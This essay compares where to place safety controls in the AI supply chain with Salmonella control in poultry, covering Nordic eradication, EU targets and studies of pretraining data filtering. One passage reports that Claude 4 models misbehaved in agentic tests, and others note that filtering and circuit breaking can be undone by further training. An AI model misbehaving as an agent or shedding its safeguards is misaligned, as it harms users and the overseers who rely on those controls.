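# Where safety controls belong in the AI supply chain, compared with Salmonella control in poultry

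## The two poultry regimes and the AI supply chain

An upstream safety control acts near the start of a supply chain, so everything made from the treated source benefits. A downstream control acts near the end, in the hands of a processor, a seller or the person who uses the product. In the artificial intelligence (AI) supply chain, a fairly small group of companies train large general-purpose models, and a much larger group turn those models into products. Governments and companies are still arguing over which group should do the safety work. Poultry producers had a similar argument decades ago about Salmonella, a bacterium that lives in the guts of chickens and makes people ill. Some countries chose to remove the bacterium on the farm, while others accept it on raw meat and rely on the slaughterhouse and the cook to deal with it. Their experience is evidence about early and late controls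 in general if chickens and AI models are alike in the ways that matter, but it is far from obvious that they are.

In people, Salmonella causes an acute stomach illness that usually begins one to three days after infection. Most patients recover on their own. However, 1 to 15 per cent develop reactive arthritis, an inflammation of the joints, and in some severe cases the bacteria travel through the bloodstream to other organs, according to Sweden's annual report on animal disease, *Smittläget i Sverige för djursjukdomar och zoonoser 2025* (Ástvaldsson, Averhed and colleagues, 2026). *Sources, Transmission, and Control of Salmonella in Vertically Integrated Broiler Chicken Production* (Subedi, Mallavarapu and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that Salmonella causes 1.28 million domestically acquired foodborne illnesses, 12,500 hospital admissions and 238 deaths in the United States each year.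 Chicken accounts for about 19 per cent of the foodborne cases, more than any other food category. An infected chicken usually looks healthy, so detecting the infection requires a laboratory test, which someone has to pay for.

### From breeding flock to kitchen

A supermarket chicken descends from small populations of pedigree birds, called pure lines, which breeding companies select for traits such as growth and breast meat. The pure lines multiply over three generations (great-grandparents, grandparents and parents). The parent hens lay fertile eggs, a hatchery incubates them, and the day-old chicks go to a farm that raises them for meat on bedding called litter. Workers then truck the birds in crates to a slaughterhouse, which scalds, plucks, guts and chills them, and whoever cooks the meat is the last person to handle it.

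Pym gives worldwide figures from 2008 for each generation in *Commercial selection for meat and egg production*, a paper for the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization. The 45 billion broilers (chickens raised for meat) descended from 400 million parents, 10 million grandparents, tens of thousands of great-grandparents and thousands of pure-line birds. Each grandparent therefore had about 4,500 broiler descendants, and each great-grandparent had roughly a million.

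Recent American figures fit the bottom of that pyramid. The United States had 60.7 million hens laying eggs for broiler hatcheries on 1 June 2026, according to Department of Agriculture figures quoted in Poultry Times (2026). Hens of this kind laid 1.2 billion eggs in May, according to the department's own release, NASS's *Chickens and Eggs* (2026). The country raises about 9.4 billion broilers a year, or roughly 155 for each of the hens counted in June.

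The ratio is smaller when counted in flocks, which are what inspectors test. *The surveillance programme for Salmonella spp. in live animals, eggs, and meat* (Falk, Åkerstedt and colleagues, 2026) reports 4,060 broiler flocks and 370 broiler parent flocks in Norway in 2025, or about eleven to one. Most of the leverage is higher up, with the grandparents and their ancestors, and very few companies own those birds. Slides from the American Association of Avian Pathologists (AAAP) list 25 independent broiler genetics companies in the 1970s and 1980s, of which two remain.

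### Two ways of controlling Salmonella

The Nordic countries try to keep Salmonella out of the birds altogether. Sweden's programme dates back to a 1953 outbreak that spread from a slaughterhouse, made more than 9,000 people ill and killed 90 (Wierup, Wahlström and Bengtsson, 2021, *Successful Prevention of Antimicrobial Resistance in Animals*). Although the outbreak started late in the chain, the rules that followed reached back to the feed mill. Swedish producers heat-treat poultry feed, test broiler flocks before slaughter and destroy any flock that carries Salmonella of any type. Imported grandparent chicks, which are at the top of the breeding pyramid, are also tested. Norway runs a similar programme and puts the most effort per flock into the breeding birds. Adult breeding flocks are sampled every second week, while broiler flocks are sampled once, ten to nineteen days before slaughter,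 and the result must arrive before the birds leave the farm. Falk and colleagues describe Norwegian poultry as only sporadically infected.

The United States allows Salmonella on raw chicken but tries to limit the amount. Slaughterhouses wash and chill the carcasses and treat them with antimicrobials such as peroxyacetic acid, and the cook is expected to kill whatever survives. In August 2024 the Department of Agriculture proposed a partial change, a rule that would have barred the sale of raw chicken and turkey with more than 10 colony-forming units per gram (the standard count of live bacteria), or with any detectable amount of the most virulent types (CIDRAP, *USDA withdraws proposal to reduce Salmonella in poultry*). The department's Food Safety and Inspection Service withdrew the proposal on 25 April 2025 in a notice titled *Salmonella Framework for Raw Poultry Products*.

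Both regimes control Salmonella at every stage of the supply chain. Sweden still relies on slaughterhouses and cooking as well as farms, and Subedi and colleagues review many farm measures for the American industry, from vaccines to drier litter, which they want companies to combine with treatment at the plant. But Sweden puts more emphasis on the farm, so that a flock that tests positive should never reach the slaughter line, whereas American slaughter lines are designed on the assumption that contaminated birds will arrive.

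### From base model to clinic

As an example of the AI supply chain, suppose a clinic buys a tool that condenses each patient's notes into half a page for the doctor to read before an appointment.

The tool starts with a model developer, a company that trains a base model on an enormous body of text and then trains it further to follow instructions and refuse some requests. The developer may let others use the model over the internet, or it may publish the trained parameters for anyone to download, which makes the model open-weight. A software firm, the downstream developer, then fine-tunes the model, meaning that it trains the model a little more on a smaller set of examples, in this case clinical notes paired with good summaries. The firm also connects the model to the clinic's patient records. The clinic, as the deployer, decides which staff may use the tool, on which notes, and whether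 anyone has to compare the summary with the original. The doctor who reads the summary and acts on it is the end user. The patient does not use the tool but has the most to lose from a mistake.

Sources use these labels differently. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, call the firm that adapts the model a deployer, whereas the EU's AI Act gives that name to the organisation that uses the system. In their account, which applies to the clinic under either definition, no single party sees the whole chain. The developer knows the model's limitations and how it tends to fail, but not how it will be used. The firm in the middle is often smaller and less technically capable, yet it customises the model for the setting where harm can occur. The users understand their own work best, but may never hear of failures that someone further up the chain has already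 found.

*Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) adds the suppliers around this line: chip makers and cloud companies, owners of data, and intermediaries that sell services such as labelling or monitoring. The paper observes that a few well-resourced organisations dominate the making of cutting-edge models.

*Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) measures how concentrated the supply chain is. It uses a language model to extract every relationship between organisations mentioned in more than 13,000 public documents, mostly news stories, press releases and company blogs. In the part of the resulting network that concerns AI models, the best-connected tenth of the 1,204 companies hold 84.6 per cent of the recorded ties. Across all layers, including chips, data and investment, the top tenth of 3,677 companies hold 80 per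 cent. Google, NVIDIA, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic lead the overall ranking. Counting only ties in which one organisation supplies another, 852 organisations lie within two steps downstream of OpenAI.

A tenth of 1,204 companies is still about 120, so the researchers' concentration index may be a better gauge. For AI models, the index is the same as if about 28 companies shared all the ties equally. That is a concentrated industry, but far less concentrated than broiler genetics, which has two firms. The map also counts ties without measuring how much money or traffic flows through them, and Cen and colleagues expect that weighting by revenue would show more concentration. But they began their searches from 36 large model providers, so the map covers the area around those providers best, and some of their prominence comes from the method.

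The two supply chains also differ in structure. *Using stochastic dynamic modelling to estimate the sensitivity*, a study of Danish Salmonella testing, describes a production pyramid in which animals move strictly from top to bottom. Broilers never become breeding stock. AI supply runs in loops, because a company can be upstream in one relationship and downstream in another, and user data often goes back to improve the model it came from.

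### Inherited and added hazards

Salmonella can reach a chick in two ways. In vertical transmission, an infected hen passes it to her offspring through the egg. In horizontal transmission, the bird picks it up from its surroundings, including feed, water, rodents, wild birds, people's boots, and other chickens in the house. The European Food Safety Authority's opinion *Salmonella control in poultry flocks and its public health impact* also recognises an intermediate case, pseudo-vertical transmission, in which a hatching chick is exposed to bacteria on the outside of its egg. For practical purposes this belongs with the vertical route, since the infection still comes from the breeding farm.

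*Estimating the Public Health Impact of Setting Targets at the European Level* identifies two types of Salmonella, Enteritidis and Typhimurium, as having the greatest potential to pass from breeding hens to their offspring. An outbreak of Enteritidis that began in Norway in late 2024 spread from breeding birds down the pyramid and accounted for eight of the thirteen poultry flocks that tested positive in 2025. Connections between farms make such outbreaks larger. Subedi and colleagues point out that one contaminated breeding flock can seed hundreds of growing farms through a shared hatchery, but that a contaminated feed mill can do the same. Feed is a horizontal route, so a hazard can spread widely without coming from the parents.

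Nobody can say in general which route matters more. A meta-analysis that Subedi and colleagues cite reported Salmonella detection rates of 48.5 per cent in hatcheries, 25.4 per cent in litter, 4.8 per cent in feed and 2 per cent in water. These rates don't measure how much each source contributes to infection, and a hatchery can be contaminated by either route. The underlying studies also differed in where and how they sampled.

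AI products have a matching pair of hazards. An inherited hazard is a fault or dangerous ability that a product gets from its base model. If the clinic's base model tends to fill gaps in a text with plausible inventions, every summariser, legal tool and accounting tool built on it starts out with that tendency. An added hazard first appears when someone modifies the model, connects it to other software or uses it in a particular setting. The software firm might fine-tune the model on notes from a hospital whose abbreviations mean something else at the clinic, or the link to the records might fetch the wrong patient's allergies. The clinic might add a hazard without changing the software, by telling doctors that they no longer need to open the full notes.

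Some hazards don't fit neatly into either category. Reed and colleagues note that a risk may arise from the interaction of technologies from different companies and stay hidden until somebody uses the finished system. If the base model gives less weight to the middle of a long document, and the software firm happens to put the allergy list there, the combination can cause harm that neither would cause alone.

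A control early in the chain cannot remove hazards that enter later. Clearing Salmonella from the breeding flock does not stop rats from bringing it onto the growing farm, and a better base model will not stop a tool from fetching the wrong patient's record. But if an inherited hazard is left to the end of the chain, every clinic has to find and fix the same fault separately, often with less knowledge of the model than its developer had.

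Faults in AI models spread differently from Salmonella in two ways. An infected hen passes Salmonella to only some of her chicks, while a copy of a model has every fault of the original, which makes upstream control look more valuable for AI than for poultry. But Salmonella also multiplies and spreads from bird to bird, so a few infected chicks can contaminate a house, whereas a flawed summariser in one clinic does not cause faults in the summariser next door. Hopkins and colleagues describe a partial exception: developers increasingly use the output of one AI system to train another, which can spread faults between systems.

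The two chains line up roughly as follows.

| Link in the poultry chain | Link in the AI chain | In the clinic example |
|---|---|---|
| Breeding flock | Model developer | The company that trains the base model |
| Hatchery and growing farm | Downstream developer | The software firm that fine-tunes the model and connects it to the records |
| Slaughterhouse | Deployer | The clinic, which sets the rules for using the tool |
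| Cook | End user | The doctor who reads the summary |
| Person who eats the chicken | Person affected by the output | The patient |

The top row is the closest match and the slaughterhouse row is probably the loosest. A slaughterhouse treats every bird in much the same way, for customers it will never meet, whereas the clinic knows what it wants the tool for and can set it up for that use. Ownership also differs. In the United States, a single company typically owns or controls by contract everything from the breeder farms to the slaughterhouse, so one management can decide where along the line to spend its safety budget. In the clinic example, three businesses make that decision, and none of them controls the others.

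In *Mapping AI Policy*, a primer for lawmakers, Curl and Rozenshtein (2026) argue that an intervention works better the more precisely it identifies a harm and the actor best positioned to prevent it. They also warn that interventions get blunter the further upstream they go. But the best-positioned actor may gain little from preventing the harm and may decline to pay for it. Policymakers therefore need to decide at which link in the supply chain a safety effort prevents the most harm for its cost, and who should have to pay for it.

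## Removing Salmonella on the farm

An eradication programme tries to eliminate Salmonella before birds reach the slaughterhouse. Producers and inspectors test the flocks, remove the infected ones, and disinfect the houses before new birds arrive. Sweden has run such a programme for more than half a century. Denmark started one in the late 1980s, when about two-thirds of its broiler flocks were infected, and the European Union has since set infection targets for every member state. Infection in chickens is now low in most of these countries. How much human illness the programmes prevented is less clear, and some of the gains have begun to reverse.

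### The steps of an eradication programme

Removing Salmonella from farms starts with the breeding birds, because they can pass the infection to their chicks. *Salmonella Control Programs in Denmark* (Wegener, Hald and colleagues, 2003) describes the testing done in 2000. Danish staff tested young breeding birds six times before moving them to the houses where they would lay. The first round used material from the crates that the day-old chicks arrived in. The last took place two weeks before the move and used 60 samples of droppings and 60 of blood. Once the hens were laying, staff sampled the houses every week and the newly hatched chicks every second week. Hatcheries tested their wet dust after every hatch.

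Repeated testing matters because a single round can easily miss an infection that few birds carry. If one bird in twenty carries Salmonella, 60 samples have about a 95 per cent chance of including a carrier. If only one in a hundred does, the chance falls to about 45 per cent. The chance of detecting the infection is lower still, because tests miss some carriers. Growing bacteria from droppings detects Salmonella only if birds are shedding it that day, so the Danes also tested blood for antibodies, which a bird makes in response to infection. Wegener and colleagues concluded that growing bacteria was not sensitive enough by itself, especially for detecting Enteritidis.

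Clean chicks then need feed without Salmonella. Heat kills Salmonella in the ingredients, but the feed can pick it up again afterwards, so Swedish mills separate the "clean side", which handles feed after heating, from the rest of the mill. If a test finds Salmonella on the clean side, the mill must close until it has decontaminated the equipment.

The birds live in closed houses to keep out rodents and wild birds. There is less evidence for this step than one might expect. *Occurrence of Salmonella spp* (Wierup, Wahlström and colleagues, 2017) compared Swedish chickens kept indoors with chickens that could go outside, under the same testing rules. From 2013 to 2015, 16 of 9,794 indoor broiler flocks were infected, and none of 148 outdoor flocks. With so few outdoor flocks, their true infection rate could have been as high as 2 per cent. From 2007 to 2015, infected flocks contained 0.40 per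 cent of the outdoor birds and 0.18 per cent of the indoor ones. Sweden also has very little Salmonella in its wildlife, apart from some songbirds and hedgehogs, so outdoor access may add less risk there than elsewhere.

One or two weeks before slaughter, a worker walks through the poultry house wearing absorbent socks over their boots, and a laboratory tests the socks for Salmonella. Denmark was less strict than Sweden about a positive result. It destroyed infected breeding flocks, but sent infected broilers to separate slaughter lines, or to the ordinary line at the end of the day, so they would not contaminate clean birds.

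After an infected flock has gone, workers remove all litter and other organic material, wash and disinfect the house, and leave it empty for ten days to two weeks. This often fails to eliminate Salmonella; Wegener and colleagues put the success rate in Danish laying-hen houses at nearly 70 per cent. Swedish rules therefore require samples from the empty house to test negative before the farmer can restock. Even a negative test does not guarantee that the next flock will stay free of infection. One Swedish broiler farm had six infected flocks in two and a half years, all with Agona, an uncommon type of Salmonella.

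### Why the top of the pyramid comes first

The main reason to start with breeding birds is that there are far fewer of them. At the worldwide ratio of about 4,500 broilers to each grandparent bird, about 22,000 grandparents could supply all 98.5 million broilers that Sweden raised in 2018. A country can afford to test 22,000 birds repeatedly, but not 98.5 million. Testing broilers also finds the problem late, because the farmer has already raised the flock by the time it tests positive.

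Shared hatcheries increase the benefit of removing Salmonella from breeding flocks, because a chick from a clean hen can pick up Salmonella from an infected chick that hatched beside it. A hatchery that takes eggs only from clean flocks protects every farm it supplies against this kind of spread.

How much protection that gives depends on how the remaining infections arrive. In Denmark, investigators could nearly always trace an infected broiler flock to an infected hatchery or parent flock, and few infections seemed to come from the surroundings. In Sweden, by contrast, only 24 of the 61 broiler flocks that tested positive between 2007 and 2015 had caught the infection from parent flocks or a hatchery. Perfect control in parent flocks and hatcheries would have prevented those 24 infections, but probably not the other 37.

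The 24 flocks were also concentrated in three years, with three in 2007, 15 in 2010 and six in 2015. One contaminated hatchery accounted for nearly all of the 17 flocks infected in 2010. In quiet years, Sweden found only one or two infected flocks. Keeping the top tier clean keeps infections very low in ordinary years, but when that control fails, many farms are infected at once.

### Sweden: keeping Salmonella out

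Accounts of Sweden's Salmonella control usually start with the 1953 outbreak, which killed 90 people, but imported food also worried the authorities. In a separate outbreak, meat from South America infected 500 people. Rules introduced in 1961 required anyone who found Salmonella in animals, people, feed or food to report it, and kept infected herds under restrictions until the infection was gone. Farmers were not allowed to use antibiotics to clear it.

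Sweden introduced its other controls one at a time, often with industry acting before government. Wierup and colleagues date the first feed controls to 1958, when investigators looking into anthrax from imported meat-and-bone meal kept finding Salmonella in the meal too. Heat treatment of poultry feed followed in 1972. Voluntary testing of broiler flocks before slaughter began in 1970 and became compulsory in 1984; laying hens followed in 1994. Sweden already had a network of veterinary laboratories, with equipment and staff, from its campaigns against tuberculosis and brucellosis in cattle.

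Since 1971, Swedish law has treated animal products contaminated with any type of Salmonella as unfit to eat. Although this rule applies at the far end of the supply chain, Wierup and colleagues think it helped make farmers comply, because they could not sell contaminated products.

Salmonella control on Swedish farms does not protect shoppers from contaminated imported meat. When Sweden and Finland joined the EU in 1995, they gave up routine border checks but obtained special guarantees. Suppliers in other member states must test fresh meat and eggs bound for the two countries and may ship only consignments that test negative. Meat that will be heat-treated is exempt. Denmark later obtained similar guarantees for eggs and broiler meat. Imported live birds could also bring in Salmonella, so the Swedish poultry industry kept its own import controls for them after 1995.

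Sweden's most impressive result was avoiding the Enteritidis epidemic that spread through laying hens in much of the world in the late 1980s. By one estimate, Germany alone had two million human infections a year. Sweden was testing imported grandparent chicks at the time, and Wierup and colleagues credit those tests, together with the feed controls, with keeping the strain out of Swedish poultry. This is the judgement of people close to the programme, several of whom worked at the state veterinary institute. But the comparison with Germany is more informative than Sweden's own figures, because both countries faced the same strain in the same years.

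Sweden has no good baseline from before its controls, because the 1953 outbreak was an extraordinary event and systematic testing of broilers began only in 1970. Wegener and colleagues argued that other countries could not adopt the Swedish model, since it depends on starting nearly free of Salmonella. On that reading, Sweden is evidence that a country can keep Salmonella out, but not that it can eliminate Salmonella that is already widespread.

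### Denmark: getting rid of it

Denmark had to remove Salmonella from its flocks after human cases climbed quickly in the second half of the 1980s as the bacteria spread among broilers. The first national programme aimed only to bring infection below 5 per cent of flocks. As it succeeded, officials moved the target towards eliminating Salmonella completely, and they tightened testing whenever progress stalled. Denmark introduced separate programmes for pigs and laying hens later, after Salmonella had spread in them too.

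| Animals | Flocks or herds infected | Human illnesses attributed to them, per 100,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| Broilers | Over 65% (1988–89) to under 5% (2000) | 30.8 (1988) to 0.5 (2001) |
| Pigs, large herds | 22.2% (1993) to 10.4% (1998) | 22.0 (1993) to 3.0 (2001) |
| Laying hens | Over 7% (1998) to under 2% (2001) | 57.7 (1997) to 15.5 (2001) |

The figures in the last column are estimates. Salmonella has many subtypes, and some live almost entirely in one kind of animal. Danish researchers assigned the human cases caused by such a subtype to that animal, then divided the cases caused by widespread subtypes among the animals in proportion. The method needs thorough sampling of all the main animals and foods, which Denmark had. Broilers, pigs and hens together accounted for only half to three-quarters of human cases each year. The rest came from beef, imported food, foreign travel and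 unknown sources.

Without this breakdown, the broiler programme might have looked like a failure, because clearing Salmonella from the broiler breeding pyramid had no effect on the pyramid for laying hens. By 1997, nearly a decade after the programme began, eggs were causing almost twice as much illness as chicken meat had in 1988.

Farmers had commercial reasons to take part. They got better prices for Salmonella-free birds, and in 1993 a large retailer stopped selling Danish chicken because the chicken could not meet the 5 per cent limit.

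### Britain: vaccinating the hens

Denmark did not use vaccines, partly because a vaccinated hen makes antibodies much as an infected one does, which makes the blood test hard to interpret. In Britain, by contrast, the egg industry's Lion scheme, which covers most British eggs, required its members from 1998 to vaccinate young hens against Enteritidis. Vaccination makes a hen less likely to become infected and to lay contaminated eggs, so it can help even on a farm where cleaning has failed, though it does not clear the house of the bacterium.

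Laboratory reports of the most common strain of Enteritidis in England and Wales fell from nearly 15,000 in 1997 to fewer than 600 in 2009. Government surveys found Salmonella in about one in 100 boxes of six eggs in the mid-1990s and one in 290 in 2003. In 2024 Northern Ireland, the only part of the United Kingdom that still reports under the EU system, found Enteritidis or Typhimurium in one of its 819 adult laying flocks.

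The timing fits vaccination well, but the Lion scheme also brought in hygiene rules, date stamps and a way to trace eggs back to the farm. Britain's experience shows at least that upstream control can work by making the animals harder to infect, as well as by eradication in the Swedish sense.

### The EU's targets

An earlier EU directive tried to control Salmonella through testing and slaughter without vaccines, but according to Wegener and colleagues, most member states could not or would not carry it out. Regulation 2160/2003 is more flexible, letting each country run its own control programme, which may include vaccination, as long as it meets common targets. For broilers and turkeys, no more than 1 per cent of flocks may carry Enteritidis or Typhimurium. The limit for laying hens is 2 per cent. For breeding chickens it is 1 per cent, but covers five types of Salmonella.

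Before the targets took effect, an EU survey in 2005–06 found Salmonella in about 24 per cent of broiler flocks, and one of the two target types in 11 per cent. In 2024 the figures were 4.3 per cent and 0.29 per cent, according to *The European Union One Health 2024 Zoonoses Report* (2025), the annual account of animal-borne disease by the EU's food safety and disease control agencies, EFSA and ECDC. Reported human cases fell from more than 190,000 in 2004 (about 42 per 100,000 people) to 79,703 in 2024 (18.6 per 100,000), though the EU's membership changed in between.

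The choice of target types matters a lot. Italy found Salmonella in 8,232 of its 28,570 broiler flocks in 2024, almost 29 per cent, and still met the target easily because only ten of those flocks carried a target type. Sweden would have destroyed all 8,232. A good argument for the narrower rule is that Enteritidis and Typhimurium (with its close variant) cause about 80 per cent of infections caught within the EU. Infantis, by far the most common type in broilers, causes about 3 per cent. But a farm that controls only two types still sends contaminated birds to slaughter.

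### What the records can prove

All of these compare one place with itself at an earlier time, and most of the programmes began during or just after a surge in illness. Surges tend to subside anyway, because a strain runs out of new flocks to infect or people become more careful. A fall in illness after a programme starts is therefore weaker evidence that the programme worked than it looks.

Denmark's record holds up best against this objection. Its three programmes started years apart, and illness from each animal fell after that animal's programme began. It seems unlikely that three natural declines happened to coincide with three government programmes. The improvement also lasted. In 2024, Denmark found Salmonella of any type in 12 of 4,239 broiler flocks.

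Climate is also a poor explanation for the Danish result. Denmark had much the same climate when two-thirds of its broiler flocks were infected as when fewer than 5 per cent were. Cold winters and scarce wild carriers may still help the Nordic countries keep Salmonella out of their flocks, and human cases across Europe peak in summer.

Human case counts are less reliable. France's official rate fell from 28.7 per 100,000 people in 2021 to 16.4 in 2022, even though the number of cases it reported rose from 9,315 to 11,162. The rate fell because France had changed its reporting system, and statisticians treated the old system as covering 48 per cent of the population and the new one as covering everybody. Comparisons between countries are even less reliable. Italy, which has many infected flocks, reported 4.5 cases per 100,000 people in 2024, while Sweden, which had no infected broiler flocks,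 reported 15.3. The difference presumably comes at least partly from how often sick people see a doctor, how often doctors order tests, and how many people bring an infection home from a holiday.

Travel can also hide a programme's success, because Swedish farm rules can't protect Swedes from food they eat abroad. Across the EU, about 13 per cent of the 2024 cases with a known origin were infected outside the patient's own country. Türkiye accounted for about a quarter of infections from outside the EU, more than any other country. A farm programme should be measured by the illness caused by the food it covers, which the Danish method estimates, rather than by national totals.

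The hardest problem in measuring the effect of farm controls is that governments and producers changed several things at once. Danish shops at some point began receiving all their eggs through a cold chain, and processors pasteurised the eggs from infected flocks, so the fall in egg-related illness can't be credited to farm controls alone. Infection in large pig herds roughly halved, but illness from pork fell by more than 85 per cent. Denmark was also sending pigs from the worst herds to special slaughterhouses and heat-treating some of their meat. The farm measures may have prevented much of the illness from pork, but the figures don't show how much.

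However, EFSA and ECDC found no significant correlation between Enteritidis in laying hens and human cases of the same type over the ten years to 2024. They warn that data quality varies a lot between years and countries. Once infection in flocks is low, small changes in it may also have little effect on the number of people who fall ill. Either way, the large falls of the 1990s are not evidence that the next small reduction will bring a matching health benefit.

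Together, the records are strong evidence that a full programme can nearly clear Salmonella from a country's broilers and reduce the illness that comes from eating them. They provide little evidence about which step contributes most, and they cannot show what the Danish programme would have achieved without its fairly wealthy, well-organised industry.

### Losing ground

The number of EU member states that met all of their poultry targets fell from 19 in 2022 to 15 in 2023 and 14 in 2024. Over the ten years to 2024, infection rose significantly in breeding chickens and breeding turkeys, the birds whose health most affects the rest of the supply chain. In 2024, 2.7 per cent of adult breeding flocks of chickens carried some type of Salmonella, up from 2.1 per cent two years earlier. For breeding turkeys the figure more than doubled, from 4.3 to 9.1 per cent.

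Missing a 1 per cent target is less alarming in a small country, where a couple of infected flocks can be enough. Finland missed it in 2024 with two infected breeding flocks out of 144. Human cases rose from 52,690 in 2020 to 79,703 in 2024, but EFSA and ECDC attribute the rise mainly to the pandemic, which disrupted reporting in the earlier years. In most of the countries with a rising trend, rates were still no higher than before the pandemic.

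Poland's result is harder to dismiss because it had 36 breeding flocks with target types, more than a third of the EU total. The tests may also understate how many flocks are infected. In the countries that reported both kinds of test, official inspectors found target types in 1.9 per cent of the broiler flocks they sampled, while producers' own checks found them in 0.24 per cent. In Poland the figures were 2.5 per cent and 0.03 per cent. Inspectors may visit farms they already suspect, which would explain some of the difference, but an eighty-fold gap is hard to explain that way alone. Producers who find Salmonella may lose a flock that they would usually keep if they missed it.

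Even Sweden missed the breeding target in 2024. Eight of its 137 adult breeding flocks had Enteritidis, the type it had kept out in the 1980s. None of its 3,621 broiler flocks tested positive that year. Tests on breeding flocks seem to have caught the infection before it spread, as the system was designed to do, though the breeding figure also includes the parents of laying hens, so the eight flocks may have had few or no broiler descendants. In Norway's recent outbreak, the infection did spread from breeding birds to the flocks below them.

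EFSA and ECDC do not claim to know why progress has stalled, but the explanations they consider include poor sampling and countries relaxing their controls too early. Both mistakes are easy to make when infection is rare, because nearly every test comes back negative and the programme seems to spend money without result. Yet finding the remaining infections takes more testing than before. An inspector who samples flocks at random must test about 300 to have a 95 per cent chance of finding an infected flock when 1 per cent are infected, and about 3,000 when 0.1 per cent are. Farmers also now keep some laying hens for longer, which may contribute to the problem. The two agencies suggest stronger vaccination for those flocks, along with stricter hygiene and better sampling.

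As of early December 2026, the latest EU-wide figures are for 2024. Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment (BfR) has published national results for 2025 in *Salmonellen-Bekämpfungsprogramm*, which describes Salmonella findings as still low, with trends that differ by type of poultry.

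## What model developers can fix before release

A model developer, the counterpart of a poultry breeding company, has four main controls. It can filter dangerous material out of the training data, train the model to refuse certain requests, use separate software to screen the model's inputs and outputs, and release the model in stages while testing it. Filtering is the closest of the four to eradication. Recent experiments suggest that it works fairly well on specialised knowledge, costs little and survives ordinary use, but that anyone with a copy of the model and the right data can reverse it cheaply.

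### Which controls travel with the model

Language models get most of their knowledge from pretraining, in which they learn to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. A developer can filter this text before training starts by deleting material on a dangerous subject. Every copy of the model then has the same gap in its knowledge.

In refusal training, which comes after pretraining, the developer trains the model on examples of requests it should decline, and the model learns to decline similar ones. Every copy of the model inherits this behavior too, but also keeps the knowledge from pretraining. *Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) calls safety measures added at this stage brittle, because unsafe patterns learned in pretraining are hard to remove later.

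Refusal training also works best in situations that resemble its training examples. Anthropic investigated why its Claude 4 models misbehaved in tests where they acted as agents, carrying out tasks with software tools. It mostly blamed a gap in the safety training, the vast majority of which was ordinary chat without tools. A software firm that connects a chat model to patient records may likewise be using it in situations the developer didn't train it for.

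A safety classifier is a separate program that reads the user's request and the model's answer and blocks the exchange if it looks dangerous. Developers run classifiers on their own servers, so these can protect every product that uses the model over the internet, but not a copy that runs on somebody else's computer.

In a staged release, the developer tests a model or feature, then widens access as it gains confidence. For example, before launching a tool that lets Claude operate a computer, Anthropic found that the tool could help people produce and distribute spam. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* reports that the company developed new detection and enforcement methods before the launch, including an option to disable the tool for accounts that showed signs of misuse. A developer can also tighten access after release if the model is still on its servers, but it cannot recall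 parameters that people have already downloaded.

| Control | Protects products that use the model over the internet | Travels with a downloaded copy |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering the training data | Yes | Yes, until someone trains the missing knowledge back in |
| Refusal training | Yes | Yes, but further training can weaken it |
| Classifiers on the developer's servers | Yes, while they are switched on | No |
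| Staged release | Yes, and the developer can reverse a step | No, because publication is final |

### Filtering the training data

The largest openly documented test of filtering comes from EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, and the UK government's AI Security Institute. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. They trained one on an ordinary collection of text and the others on the same collection after removing material related to biological weapons.

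Their two-step filter first searched each document for technical terms taken from about 24,000 scientific documents on the subject. A document with at least two of those terms then went to a small language model, which classified the content as dangerous or as ordinary biology. The strictest version skipped the second step and deleted every document the word list flagged, which was 8.4 per cent of those in the main phase of training and 9.4 per cent in a shorter final phase. The two-step filter used less than 1 per cent of the computing used for training.

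The researchers measured what the models had lost with a public multiple-choice test of knowledge that is harmless in itself but related to biological weapons. Always picking the longest of the four answers scored 46 per cent, so they dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a version in which the model rated each answer without seeing the others. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their scores on general knowledge and common sense did not noticeably fall.

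Anthropic published a similar experiment in the same month with a more modest result. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, removed material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the training data. Accuracy on a test of dangerous knowledge fell from 33.7 to 30.8 per cent. Guessing would score 25 per cent, so filtering removed a third of the model's advantage over guessing, with no significant loss on the harmless tests. The unfiltered model scored less than nine points above guessing, so it is hard to tell how much the same filter would reduce a more capable model's dangerous knowledge.

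Both teams removed whole documents, which discards a long and useful article if it has two dangerous sentences in it. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens, the words and pieces of words that a model reads. Their models were too small to have measurable dangerous abilities, so they used medicine as a stand-in and tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping biology. After token filtering, their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing. When they removed whole documents, the equivalent figure was about one-thirtieth. The token-filtered model scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions and slightly worse than normal on biology, with no visible loss in other subjects.

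Rathi and Radford found that one form of token filtering made it easier to train a model to refuse medical questions, even though the filtering limited what the model knew about medicine. After the same refusal training, the filtered model declined medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered one, and it still answered ordinary requests. But the model trained without whole medical documents refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones. Developers can therefore combine filtering with refusal training, but how well this works depends on how they filter.

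Filtering had a greater effect on larger models in Rathi and Radford's experiments, which is encouraging. However, all the models of known size in these studies are far smaller than the leading commercial ones, and O'Brien and colleagues' models were weak even for their size. A stronger model may be able to infer some of the removed information from related facts left in the training data.

Filtering also can't stop a model from using information that someone gives it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when given the abstracts. A model that can search the web might therefore find what its developer removed. The researchers point out that a person with the same search tool could find the text too, so the model may add little. I expect this argument to weaken as models get better at combining and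 applying what they find.

Filtering also doesn't seem to work on general tendencies, such as producing abusive language or trying to comply with harmful requests. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that precise scientific knowledge comes from a small share of documents, which a developer can find and delete, while a tendency can arise without any particular knowledge. This is a serious limitation for the clinic. Its base model fills gaps with plausible inventions, which looks much more like a tendency than knowledge, and there is no obvious set of documents to delete.

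### How long the effect lasts

Many firms fine-tune models for innocent reasons, as the clinic's software supplier does. O'Brien and colleagues imitated this by training their models further on Wikipedia text. The filtered models did not regain the missing knowledge. By contrast, circuit breaking, which disrupts a finished model's processing of a dangerous subject, quickly stopped working. Filtering therefore seems to be a durable upstream control when downstream developers have no interest in the missing knowledge.

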